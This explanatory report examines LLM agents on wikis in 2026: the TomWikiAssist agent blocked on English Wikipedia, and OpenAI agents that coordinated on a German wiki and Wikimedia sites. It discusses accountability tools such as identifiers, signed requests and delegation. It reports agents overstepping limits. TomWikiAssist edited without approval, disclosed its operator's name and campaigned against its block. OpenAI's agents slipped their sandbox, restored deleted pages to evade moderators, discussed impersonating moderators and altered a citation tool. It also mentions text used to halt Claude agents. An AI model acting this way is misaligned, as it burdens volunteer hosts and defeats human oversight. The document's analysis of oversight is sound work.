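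Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) quotes a statement by Mezzell that spammers had noticed Google still gave weight to links from Digg and arrived within hours of the launch. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors' tools, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough." Votes decided what people saw on Digg, so bots could distort the whole site just by voting.

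Bots were only one cause. Reuters reported that Digg had also failed to find a market against established platforms, and Digg's post on X mentioned only this second reason. The two problems probably made each other worse. The same number of attackers produces a higher proportion of bots on a site with few human members, and those members have less reason to stay if they doubt that the votes are real.

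New sites also have a harder time detecting bots. Every account on Digg's beta was at most a few months old, so account age could not distinguish members from spammers, and the company had little record of how its real members normally behaved. Reddit has had two decades to build such a record.

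## Who answers for an agent: the TomWikiAssist case

Moderators who know that an account is automated still need to find a person who can stop it and repair what it has done. On the English Wikipedia, that person is the bot's operator. In March 2026, an LLM agent called TomWikiAssist tested this arrangement, because it answered editors' questions itself and its operator did not at first come forward.

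### What Wikipedia expects of an operator

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot's contributions "remain the responsibility of its operator". If the bot malfunctions, the operator has to repair the damage, and the policy makes no exception for damage the operator did not intend or could not have foreseen. Running a bot without approval can lead to sanctions for the operator as well as a block on the bot's account.

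These duties mean little if nobody can reach the operator, so the bot's user page must name the operator's account. Answering questions is a condition of running any bot, and operators who aren't sure they can do so should make sure someone else will.

A related rule on bot-like editing, known on Wikipedia as "MEATBOT", covers fast or large-scale edits that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person would not make. Editing quickly is not an offence in itself. In a dispute under this rule, it does not matter whether a bot, a person with a script, or a person with no software made the edits. The editor must stop the disruption, or an administrator may block the account.

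Holding the operator of a script responsible is practical because the operator can read the code, find out why the bot made a particular edit, and change the line that caused it. The operator of an LLM agent may know no more about an edit than the editor who is complaining about it.

### What happened in March 2026

TomWikiAssist ran on Anthropic's language model Claude. The Wikipedian names OpenClaw as the software that let it act on its own, while the agent's blog names NanoClaw, a similar program. Its operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The account edited pages about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created articles, including "Long Bets" (a project for public wagers about the future), "Constitutional AI" (a training method Anthropic developed),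 and "Scalable Oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check).

Reports disagree about when the agent began editing. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) give the first week of March. But Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes the agent's statement that it had been editing "for weeks" before the block, which would put its first edits in February. The agent later described its work as editing "at scale", but one account gives a total of 41 edits, which is only about six a day even if the agent made all of them in the first week of March.

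Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as machine-generated on 6 March, according to The Wikipedian. An editor, SecretSpectre, left a standard warning on TomWikiAssist's talk page that an edit looked like the work of a chatbot and might contain invented citations. *Being Flagged* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, dates the warning to 7 March. Time zones could explain the difference.

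The agent replied to SecretSpectre and added a notice to its user page disclosing that an AI agent operated the account. In the notice, it promised to take responsibility for "verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add". The agent wrote in its blog post that it should have disclosed the AI's role from the start.

An editor then posted text intended to make programs based on Claude stop responding. The Wikipedian reports that the agent stopped responding, but Gizmodo reports that the attempt failed. An administrator, Ilyas Lebleu, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. Lebleu edits Wikipedia as Chaotic Enby, according to ForkLog. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chaotic Enby also proposed the guideline on machine-written text that editors adopted later that month.

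Blocked accounts can usually still post on their own talk pages. Within a week, Lebleu asked on the agent's talk page what it had been for, in case it was still running. The agent replied a day later with a long answer that included the full name of its supposed operator.

*The Interrogation* (2026), TomWikiAssist's blog post dated 12 March, describes what followed. Lebleu asked whether "Bryan" had instructed the agent to edit Wikipedia or whether it had decided to on its own. The agent answered that Bryan had set a general direction but that it had chosen the articles. It added that he had not reviewed the edits before they went live and had learned of them the same way the editors did. Another editor asked for Bryan's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, which the agent declined to give. The editor then emailed the account, asking "Is this Bryan?"

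Somebody also tried the halting text again, but it had no effect. The editor whom the agent later accused over the halting text checked the public history of the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed the program between the two attempts. If so, the operator was maintaining the agent while Wikipedia editors were still trying to identify them.

The agent then used its talk page to file what was in effect a conduct complaint against the editor. It relied on three of Wikipedia's rules:

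- **Civility:** The editor had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots.
- **Harassment:** The halting text interfered with its ability to take part in the discussion.
- **Personal attacks:** Requests for its operator's identity were an attack on a private individual.

The block prevented the agent from taking the complaint to the noticeboard where administrators handle such cases, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it there. Instead, an administrator removed its access to the talk page. The agent continued to protest on its blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Interrogation*, written by one of the parties, calls the block fair and objects to the questioning. As The Wikipedian points out, it doesn't mention the conduct complaint, so the account is incomplete.

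404 Media first reported the story in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The agent's operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modelling. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, Jacobs said important material was missing from Wikipedia and he had thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it.

### How the rules held up

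The table compares the main duties in the bot policy with what happened.

| Duty | What happened |
|---|---|
| Get approval before the bot edits | Nobody applied |
| Make it clear that the account is automated | The user page disclosed it only after a warning |
| Identify the operator's Wikipedia account | The agent gave a person's name after the block |
| Have the operator answer questions | The agent answered them from its own account |
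| Repair damage | The agent corrected some citation errors before the block |

The approval rule mattered most because it let Lebleu block the account without first finding out who ran it or deciding what speed was too fast.

Malwarebytes reports that the agent didn't apply for approval because it objected to how slow the process was, while IBTimes UK reports that it relied on what it considered a plausible interpretation of the rules. Neither reason would excuse Jacobs, because the policy requires the operator to apply, and an operator who leaves this to a program is still responsible if the program misreads the rules.

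The rule on bot-like editing fits the case less well, because it is aimed at fast or large-scale work, and 41 edits by a single account are neither. But its underlying idea, that the method should not matter, helped to settle one doubt. Some editors suspected that TomWikiAssist was a person pretending to be an agent. One editor replied that there was "no meaningful difference in how we proceed" between the two. That is right for the articles, since Wikipedia already had a rule against using language models to write new articles from scratch, and it applied to people too.

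The agent also did several things nobody had asked it to do. It identified itself as an agent on its user page, though the warning had only called its text suspicious. After another editor pointed out faulty citations in "Constitutional AI", the agent fixed them the same day, its blog reports. It also answered questions promptly, which some human operators fail to do. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* reports that Lebleu thought editors had been "pretty lucky" that this agent worked in the open. They were lucky in the sense that no Wikipedia rule caused this openness. It probably came from how Anthropic had trained the model and how Jacobs had set it up, and another operator could have told the same model to keep quiet.

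### An agent's promise to take responsibility

The user page included a promise that the agent would take responsibility for its content. Human editors who make this promise will remember it a month later, and they would lose their reputation on the site and their right to edit if they broke it.

TomWikiAssist could keep part of its promise by checking citations against a database, as it reported doing, and correcting mistakes when somebody pointed them out. But it couldn't guarantee that it would continue, because Jacobs could change its instructions, replace its model or switch it off at any time. It also couldn't fix anything once Lebleu had blocked it. The program would have lost nothing from a ban, and Jacobs could have given it another account.

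The promise on the agent's user page did not change who was responsible, because the policy holds the operator responsible regardless of what is written there. But a newcomer who found an error might reasonably have believed the notice and written to the agent instead of its operator. It would make sense to require a contact other than the agent's account, even if the agent replies faster than its operator.

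In *The Interrogation*, the agent argued that it was not quite a bot or a person, and that Wikipedia's procedures assume someone who can be reasoned with and who persists between sessions. The second claim fairly describes talk pages and block appeals, but it is less convincing about the bot policy, which has always sent editors to the operator when an account can't be reasoned with. The agent also presented "Who runs this?" as a strange question to ask instead of asking about the edits, but every approved bot's user page must name its operator before the bot makes its first edit.

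Even if Jacobs had come forward at once, he would have had more trouble explaining the edits than a script's operator would. If an editor had asked why the agent wrote about Constitutional AI, a method from the company that made its model, Jacobs could have asked the agent. It wrote that it edited articles because it found the topics interesting, but a language model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence of what produced them. To give a better answer, Jacobs would have needed a log of the agent's instructions, the pages it read and the drafts it discarded. The bot policy doesn't require such a log, because a script's code mostly serves the same purpose.

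Repairing the damage would have been easier. Checking 41 edits at five minutes each would take about three and a half hours, though whole new articles would take longer. Jacobs could have done this in an afternoon, but an operator who let an agent run for a year might face weeks of work.

### A name that editors could not use

Wikipedia forbids editors from posting another editor's personal information unless that person has already revealed it on the site. The bot policy is compatible with this rule because it requires the operator's account name, which can be a pseudonym. TomWikiAssist instead gave editors its operator's full name, which the bot policy did not require and the privacy rule protects. Published reports of the case don't mention any account belonging to Jacobs.

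Editors then had to decide who, if anyone, had broken the privacy rule. The policy treats a bot's account as an alternative account of its operator, so if Jacobs was the operator, he had in effect revealed his own name, whether or not he knew about it. But the only evidence on the talk page that he was the operator was the agent's statement, and a language model can make up a name or pick one from a file. If the agent had named the wrong person, editors who repeated the name would have spread a false accusation against a stranger.

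Jacobs later spoke to reporters as the agent's operator, so the name was right, but editors couldn't have known that in the second week of March. They could have removed the name and asked whoever ran the agent to post from their own account. Asking for GitHub and LinkedIn profiles went beyond the policy, so the agent's complaint was partly justified, although calling the request a personal attack was an exaggeration.

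### Who directed the protests?

Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia, Gizmodo reports. Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* states as fact that a human operator directed the protests. Jacobs's words don't establish that, because a suggestion to write about the block could just as easily have produced a neutral summary.

According to tom-assistant, in *Tom's Blog*, the agent drafts a post and then waits 24 to 48 hours, to prevent angry reactions to events such as a rejection. Jacobs then reviews the post before it goes online. If they followed this procedure, Jacobs read *The Interrogation* before it was published and let it through. Malwarebytes reports that the agent observed the waiting period, but not whether Jacobs reviewed the post. The dates on the posts don't help much either, because under the procedure each file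 carries the date the agent drafted it.

It is also unclear how much he supervised the edits. ForkLog reports that he stopped monitoring the agent closely after its first edits, which implies that he watched some of them. That is hard to reconcile with the agent's statement that he learned about its edits only when the editors did.

Jacobs is responsible for the articles and the complaint whether he dictated them or was unaware of them. His level of involvement would matter if Wikipedia considered sanctions against him. The arbitrators' draft ruling on Betacommand, for instance, criticised the operator for using a bot to retaliate against a critic. It would be comparable if Jacobs had told his agent to accuse an editor of harassment. If the agent had produced the accusation on its own, his fault would be closer to negligence, and requiring him to supervise the agent might be a better response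 than a ban.

The doubt also affects what anyone can learn about LLM agents from the episode. An agent that protests against moderation without prompting would be a new problem for communities, whereas one that writes a protest at its owner's suggestion gives the owner a faster way to complain.

### The operator's objections

Jacobs called the ban an overreaction. He thought the agent was filling gaps in the encyclopedia, and the agent claimed to have checked its citations. The Wikipedian described the "Long Bets" article as competent and formatted well enough to pass a casual review, but not the work of an expert. Editors have since turned the page into a redirect. The agent's own list of its typical errors includes wrong years and poor judgments about which subjects deserve an article. Such poor judgments are hard to catch by checking citations, since every source may be real.

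Even excellent articles would not have made up for the missing approval, and the block was mild, since the operator could still apply. Adair reported that Lebleu was worried about a future agent that "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a person could, even one using a language model. TomWikiAssist had done nothing on that scale. Editors were enforcing the rule before such damage occurred, as the policy intends, but this must have looked disproportionate to Jacobs.

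He had a better case when he objected to the attempts to halt the agent with text. The first attempt came before the block and may have stopped the agent for a few days. By the time of the second, the account could write only on its own talk page, and an administrator could remove that access with one setting, and soon did. The halting text also depended on a feature of one company's model and on software that the operator controlled. A block is better for the community and fairer to the operator, because it works on every program, whatever model it uses, and leaves a public record of who imposed it and why.

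Jacobs's broader complaint was about attitudes. In an interview quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he described people as "quite disoriented and terrified" by the agent and said he was trying to empathise with them. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* summarises him as saying that the community was refusing to face up to new tools. Gadget Review reports that he also predicted agents like his would become the "new normal".

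Some editors were alarmed, and one wrote that AI agents would destroy the project and were already doing so. Editors had already been discussing protection against AI agents since mid-February, which by most accounts was before TomWikiAssist made its first edit. The discussion had drawn more than 140 comments from over 36 people by the time The Wikipedian covered it. If agents become normal, it will be more important for Wikipedia to know who runs them.

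Asked for comment, the Wikimedia Foundation left policy to the volunteer editors, who have no means of making an operator identify himself.

### Ways to tie an agent to a person

Engineers and researchers have proposed several technical links between an agent and someone who answers for it. They differ in what they prove.

An agent identifier is a label that belongs to a particular agent and leads to information about it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving one to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that people could find out, among other things, whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. An identifier for the model alone would help little here, because "Claude" describes very many agents with different operators.

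If Wikipedia had shown such an identifier beside each edit, SecretSpectre could have seen from the first article that an agent was editing and written to Jacobs directly. The agent would not have had to name him, and nobody would have needed to search for him on GitHub. The identifier could have linked to a pseudonymous account or a contact form, while a registrar held the legal name and revealed it only in serious cases. This would have satisfied the bot policy without breaking the privacy rule.

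But if operators fill in the details themselves, an identifier is reliable only if they are honest. Many programs that use Wikimedia's APIs don't identify themselves, even though doing so takes only a line of text. A model's provider could issue more reliable identifiers, since it usually knows which customer is paying. However, agents that run on freely downloadable models have no such provider, and customers may not want an AI company to tell every website what they are doing.

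**Signed web requests.** A digital signature lets a website check that a request comes from the holder of a particular key. Web Bot Auth, a proposal that engineers at the internet company Cloudflare helped to develop, applies this to bots. It builds on an existing internet standard and works roughly as follows:

1. The operator creates two matching keys, gives the private one to the bot's software and publishes the other at a web address.
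2. The software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the site's name and the time when the signature expires.
3. The request also tells the site where to find the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.

Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, so an impostor can't impersonate a known bot. Signatures alone would have changed little in the TomWikiAssist case, because all the edits already came from one account and nobody accused an impostor of making them. A signature also couldn't have shown whether the agent or Jacobs wrote the protests, because Jacobs could use the key too.

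Signatures would have been more useful after the block. If the agent had returned under another name with the same key, Wikipedia could have connected the accounts at once, without comparing writing styles or IP addresses. But an operator can make a new key in a second, so the site would have to treat unknown keys with suspicion or link each key to a registered operator, which would amount to an approval system with better identity checks.

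**Credentials for delegated authority** let an operator give an agent limited permission to act for them, and let the website verify both the permission and who gave it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. It extends OAuth, which lets people connect an app to an online account without handing over their password.

Under Wikipedia's existing bot policy, a bot that edits at another editor's request should preferably do so through OAuth on that editor's own account. People who direct a bot must also have the skill and knowledge to keep its actions within consensus. These provisions were written for tools that carry out a specific request, but they would suit an agent too.

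In this case, Jacobs would have had to log in to his own Wikipedia account and authorise the agent there. The page histories would then have linked each edit to that account, so editors would have known whom to ask, if only by the username he had chosen. His argument that the agent picked the articles would have carried little weight, because the authorisation would have shown that he gave it the power to do so. He might also have read the drafts more carefully with his own record at stake.

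A credential can also limit what an agent may do. Wikipedia's OAuth permissions distinguish between editing existing pages and creating new ones, so Jacobs could have let the agent add to existing articles without letting it create "Long Bets". A credential that expired after a week would have made him decide whether to let the agent continue. Finer limits are harder to enforce, because software can't easily check whether an agent has kept to "uncontroversial improvements". Somebody who tricks the agent can still misuse whatever permissions it has.

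Delegation would have made the most difference of the three in the TomWikiAssist case, because editors lacked a link to a person who had accepted responsibility. Jacobs was willing to talk to reporters under his own name, so he might well have agreed to authorise the agent if Wikipedia had offered a quick way to do so. Wikipedia could encourage operators to do this by letting authorised agents edit sooner or faster, as it already exempts flagged bots from its caps on API requests. An operator who wants to stay hidden can still give an agent an ordinary username and password, and its edits will look like those of any other new member.

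## Agents that edited wikis without a declared operator in 2026

TomWikiAssist told editors what it was, and its operator eventually spoke to reporters. In two other cases in 2026, nobody applied for approval, declared the agents or answered questions about them while they were active. Between May and July, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left thousands of messages for one another on DseWiki, a German wiki about programming. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported finding activity by OpenAI's agents on its own sites.

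### Messages on DseWiki

Anyone can edit DseWiki, but hardly anyone did. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were apparently working on web research tasks with a time limit, and they used the wiki to pass answers to one another. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates:

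| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on another wiki, UseModWiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting lists of links on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents respond to a moderator's deletions by making backup copies of pages |
| 22 June | Activity drops to zero |
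| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |

Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the researchers counted roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits on DseWiki and about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined, which is compatible with the Reuters figure.

Even in the busiest week, all the agents together made about 1.3 edits a minute. English Wikipedia's norm allows a single bot twenty a minute, so a similar speed limit would not have stopped them. But DseWiki had been getting about two edits a year, and its moderators were not prepared to check thousands.

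Blocking accounts would not have helped much. The agents used 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, an average of fewer than five edits per name. Deleting pages slowed them only briefly, because one agent posted a notice telling the others where to find a backup. Some posts also discussed ways to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators.

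The moderators could have stopped the edits by making the wiki read-only for a few weeks. This would have inconvenienced almost nobody, since the site got two edits a year. But the edits they saw in early June looked like ordinary spam, which people usually just delete.

### Tracing the edits to OpenAI

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names are weak evidence of a link to OpenAI, since anyone can choose such a name. The network addresses are somewhat better evidence. According to eSecurity Planet, 98.5% of the suspected edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which many companies rent, and the researchers found related traffic from a service that ChatGPT uses to fetch web pages.

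The edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident, which leaves little doubt about who ran the agents, but the moderators didn't yet have that acknowledgement in June.

### How the case became public

Four researchers from the Nightingale collective published their findings on 4 September 2026. They had begun looking for stray agents after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. They reconstructed DseWiki's deleted pages from its edit history, which keeps old versions so that editors can undo damage.

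Reuters reported the same day that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Unnamed sources said that some of the company's investigators had wanted to look further but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that the company also disputed that the agents' conduct was hacking and said it could not respond meaningfully to "a report we have not reviewed".

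On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it called the "wiki incident". It classed the incident as misalignment, meaning that the AI had acted against its developers' intentions, and promised a framework for reporting such cases. In the statement, quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI added that the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting them. The lack of a standard may explain why OpenAI did not disclose the incident publicly, but the company could still have written to the people who ran the wiki.

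Other researchers soon found similar messages elsewhere. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. By 10 September, volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). But they could not trace the activity on most of the new sites to any company, and much of the evidence had no independent confirmation. OpenAI told Reuters, in a statement carried by Euronext, that its wider review had so far found nothing comparable to the Hugging Face breach in severity or scale.

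### What Wikimedia found

These reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own records. On 5 October, its chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, published a statement called "OpenAI rogue agent activities found on Wikimedia projects". According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), which quotes the statement at length, the foundation attributed three kinds of activity to agents it believed OpenAI ran.

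The agents edited Wikimedia's wikis without anyone seeking approval, and the Wikimedia Foundation published a list of the edits. Almost all were tests in sandbox areas, out of general readers' view. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation called these "potentially malicious edits" and thought they were meant to make the tool fetch data from other websites.

The English Wikipedia exempts brief, infrequent sandbox tests from approval, so the lack of approval is a stronger objection to the changes to the citation tool than to the tests. It is unclear whether the agents' tests were few enough to qualify. The exemption is also for operators preparing a bot for Wikipedia, and there is no sign that OpenAI was doing that.

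Second, agents tried to misuse Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts, to retrieve data from other websites, but they failed. Other agents, probably also OpenAI's, used Etherpad to take notes on their tasks.

The third kind of activity was large-scale reading. Agents made millions of requests to Wikimedia's APIs and crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata and on Wikimedia Commons, which stores images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikidata for things such as cities with a female mayor.

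The foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its systems to coordinate with one another, as they had on DseWiki, or that they had compromised its systems or data. It was still concerned about what could have happened and how much effort the investigation took. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that it relied partly on research by three outside groups, METR, Transluce and Ruby Hack.

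OpenAI said it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity, according to the Reuters story *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents possibly tied to data service disruption* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). This statement neither confirms nor disputes the attribution.

### The outage in May

The foundation wrote that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the query service. Novaknown, citing Wikimedia's review of the incident, reports that the outage lasted almost 95 hours, from the afternoon of 7 May to the early afternoon of 11 May. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were returning data more than 20 hours old.

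The engineers' notes in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) explain how heavy reading also disrupted editing:

1. Programs that collect data in bulk, known as scrapers, overloaded the query service's database.
2. The overloaded service began to refuse requests, including those from the internal program that keeps its copy of Wikidata up to date.
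3. The copy fell further and further behind.
4. The delay triggered the maxlag protection on Wikidata itself, so bots that obey maxlag had to wait before they could edit.

On Friday 8 May, the engineers imposed rate limits based on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. The outage continued through the weekend. On Monday they read the query service's own logs, found a scraper that the sample had missed, and limited it. Timeouts then returned to their usual level. Novaknown reports that the emergency limits had also affected legitimate users.

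A sample of requests can miss a scraper like this because it records the number of requests a program sends but not the work each one causes. A program that sent 1,280 very demanding queries would appear in the sample only about ten times, among requests from all of Wikimedia's readers.

How much OpenAI's agents contributed to the outage is unknown. The engineers blamed aggressive scrapers without naming the company, and the foundation has not said whether the scraper they found on Monday was OpenAI's. Even if the agents had sent 300,000 queries during the outage and none at any other time, they would have averaged less than one a second, which could be trivial or damaging depending on how complicated the queries were. The service was already fragile because it depends on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018. Tuoi Tre News reports that the agents' visits and queries seemed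 to have triggered the disruption, which goes further than the foundation's wording.

### An operator who does not know it is running a bot

Approval and disclosure rules assume that an operator intends to run a bot on the site and either applies for permission or dishonestly avoids doing so. The DseWiki case did not fit this assumption, because OpenAI had put its agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them from posting anything online. It therefore had no reason to ask a German wiki for permission, and better publicity for bot rules would not have changed this.

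Holding operators responsible for their bots, as Wikipedia does, would not have helped the moderator either, because no user page on DseWiki listed a contact. The site's most effective remedy would have been a message to someone at OpenAI who could switch the agents off. If the researchers are right, the edits in June ended because OpenAI switched the agents off when its own staff noticed them. If OpenAI had attached an identifier to all of its agents' traffic, the moderator could have known whom to contact on the first day.

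Small sites are particularly exposed. Somebody was watching DseWiki closely enough to remove posts nine days after they began, but a wiki that a teacher built for a chemistry class may have no visitors during the summer holidays. Agents could use it for weeks without anybody objecting, and the teacher might find the edits and not realise that agents made them.

### Who pays for the investigation

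Wikimedia found the work difficult even with engineers, a security team and thousands of volunteers. In Muncaster (2026), *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, Deckelmann writes that the pressure adds costs "for servers and humans" and that the burden falls on everyone else, including smaller organisations. She asks that AI companies at least run their systems so that non-profit website owners can easily identify them and choose how to interact with them. The foundation also wants OpenAI to acknowledge its responsibility to monitor and prevent such behaviour.

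The agents were part of a larger increase in automated traffic. *Mining the commons*, an article on AI companies' use of Wikipedia, reports that the bandwidth that people and programs used to download Wikimedia's images and other media had risen by 50% since January 2024. The Wikimedia Foundation has not published a separate figure for what OpenAI's agents cost it.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity. This is far more than any wiki could afford, but OpenAI's records should show which agent visited a site and what task it had. Hosts lack this information, and Wikimedia had to infer it from traffic and writing. It is therefore probably cheaper overall for OpenAI to search its records once than for every host to investigate separately.

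Wikis can recover some of the cost of bot traffic by charging heavy users. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) explains that Wikipedia copes easily with short bursts of traffic but that constant bot requests take resources away from volunteers and readers. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore offers large commercial users a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, and has made deals with companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

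*Mining the commons* objects that such deals resemble enclosure, the historical fencing off of shared land for private gain. The comparison is only partly fair, because Wikipedia remains free to read and reuse. A more practical problem is that payment covers only the use a company has planned. An agent that strays onto a public tool will not go through the paid service, and DseWiki has no paid service.

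### Making companies liable

At a Senate hearing shortly before Wikimedia's statement, members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause, as Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation*. The usual argument for liability is that whoever can prevent harm most cheaply should pay for it. OpenAI could restrict, monitor and stop its agents, while DseWiki's moderators could only delete what the agents had written.

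Liability works poorly if site owners can't prove who harmed them. Suppose a company's agents cause $1,000 of damage at each of 100 sites, but only ten owners can show whose agents they were. The company would pay $10,000 for $100,000 of damage, so it would have little reason to take care. Courts could multiply the compensation by ten, but only if they knew how many cases had gone unproven. Axios reported that volunteers could not trace most of the sites they found, which suggests the problem is serious.

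Causation is another obstacle to lawsuits. Wikimedia says that the agents may have contributed to its outage, but a court would want to know by how much. For a site like DseWiki, the loss is some hours of a volunteer's time, worth less than the fee for a lawyer's first letter. A fixed payment for each affected site might work better than lawsuits, though it would need a limit so that people did not set up empty wikis to attract agents and claim the money.

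Lawmakers would also have to decide who is liable. There is little doubt in the DseWiki case, because OpenAI built and ran the agents. Anthropic built the model behind TomWikiAssist, but Bryan Jacobs ran the agent. If model developers had to pay for everything their customers' agents did, they might forbid customers from running agents on wikis, including useful ones that editors had approved.

Greig reports a more general objection from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that people should accept "some bad things happening" in return for what the technology offers. Even if he is right, who should pay for the harm remains an open question. If the benefits are as large as Altman believes, companies should be able to compensate the people harmed.

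### Reporting incidents

A duty to report would make liability easier to enforce, because hosts would learn whose agents had visited them. It would also help people who never sue. Wikimedia began its investigation only after others had published theirs, and Axios reports that one researcher found further sites within hours by giving the Nightingale data to his own AI agent. Publishing the names and phrases that agents used can help many hosts at once. Companies could leave out how the agents got around their restrictions, since others might copy those methods.

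The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two days, according to Nolan's article on the German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about DseWiki but would not say when. If OpenAI discovered the agents around 22 June and the incident was serious enough to qualify, the 15-day deadline would have fallen around 7 July. The public learned of the incident almost two months after that date. A provider can meet the legal deadline by reporting confidentially to a regulator, without informing the affected site.

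No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. He said lawmakers should expand them because voluntary disclosure has its limits. Thomas Larsen, one of the Nightingale researchers, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the wiki incident immediately and should describe later ones in much more detail.

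OpenAI has since become more forthcoming. By 26 September, it had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls misaligned agent activity, according to Novaknown. It may send a notice even if it can't tell whether the data its agents reached was public. This low threshold is reasonable because the affected site can judge the harm better than OpenAI can, but the owner of a small site may not know what to do with a vague notice. A useful notice would list the dates, pages and account names so that a volunteer could find and remove the edits in an afternoon. Wikimedia has not said whether it received a notice.

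Databases compiled from news reports are a poor source for the dates of these incidents. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which has machine-written summaries, contains two entries for the DseWiki case. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the events in spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023. Both dates are wrong, and a site owner who searched old logs for them would find no trace of the agents.

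Companies can report only what they find, and they may not look very hard. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) called for mandatory independent auditing and oversight. The review of the Hugging Face breach shows the limits of voluntary access. Nolan reports that OpenAI invited three outside researchers but restricted them to roughly the week of the breach and a few days in its offices. David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, pointed out that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, but auditors would still have to choose what to read from 50 petabytes of records and could easily overlook a dormant wiki.

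## Whether to admit agents built on language models

Nobody asked the owners of DseWiki or Wikimedia's volunteers whether they wanted OpenAI's agents. Many communities already have rules about text from language models, but few of these rules mention agents.

### The rules in force

The English Wikipedia's first guideline on language models ruled out only generating new articles "from scratch" (version of 24 November 2025, quoted in Willison 2025). According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, editors replaced it on 20 March 2026 with one that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2.

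The ban has two exceptions. Editors may let a model suggest changes to their own writing if a person reviews them and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions if they know the source language well enough to check the result. The first exception was broader on 22 March, when Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models still allowed "refinements". The text that Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted on 27 March allowed only "basic copyedits".

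Stack Overflow has banned AI-written posts since December 2022. Its *Policy* (2026) also bans using a model to "reword" an answer a person wrote, a use that Wikipedia would partly allow. Moderators will probably delete such posts, and the author loses any points earned from them. MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians on the same network, is more tolerant of AI that only polishes someone's writing. It asks members to document that use and warns that posting such text frequently in a short time can still count as disruption.

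In the Fediverse, moderators of mastodon.social reportedly suspended an agent because the server doesn't host generative AI accounts, while some other servers accept approved and labelled bots.

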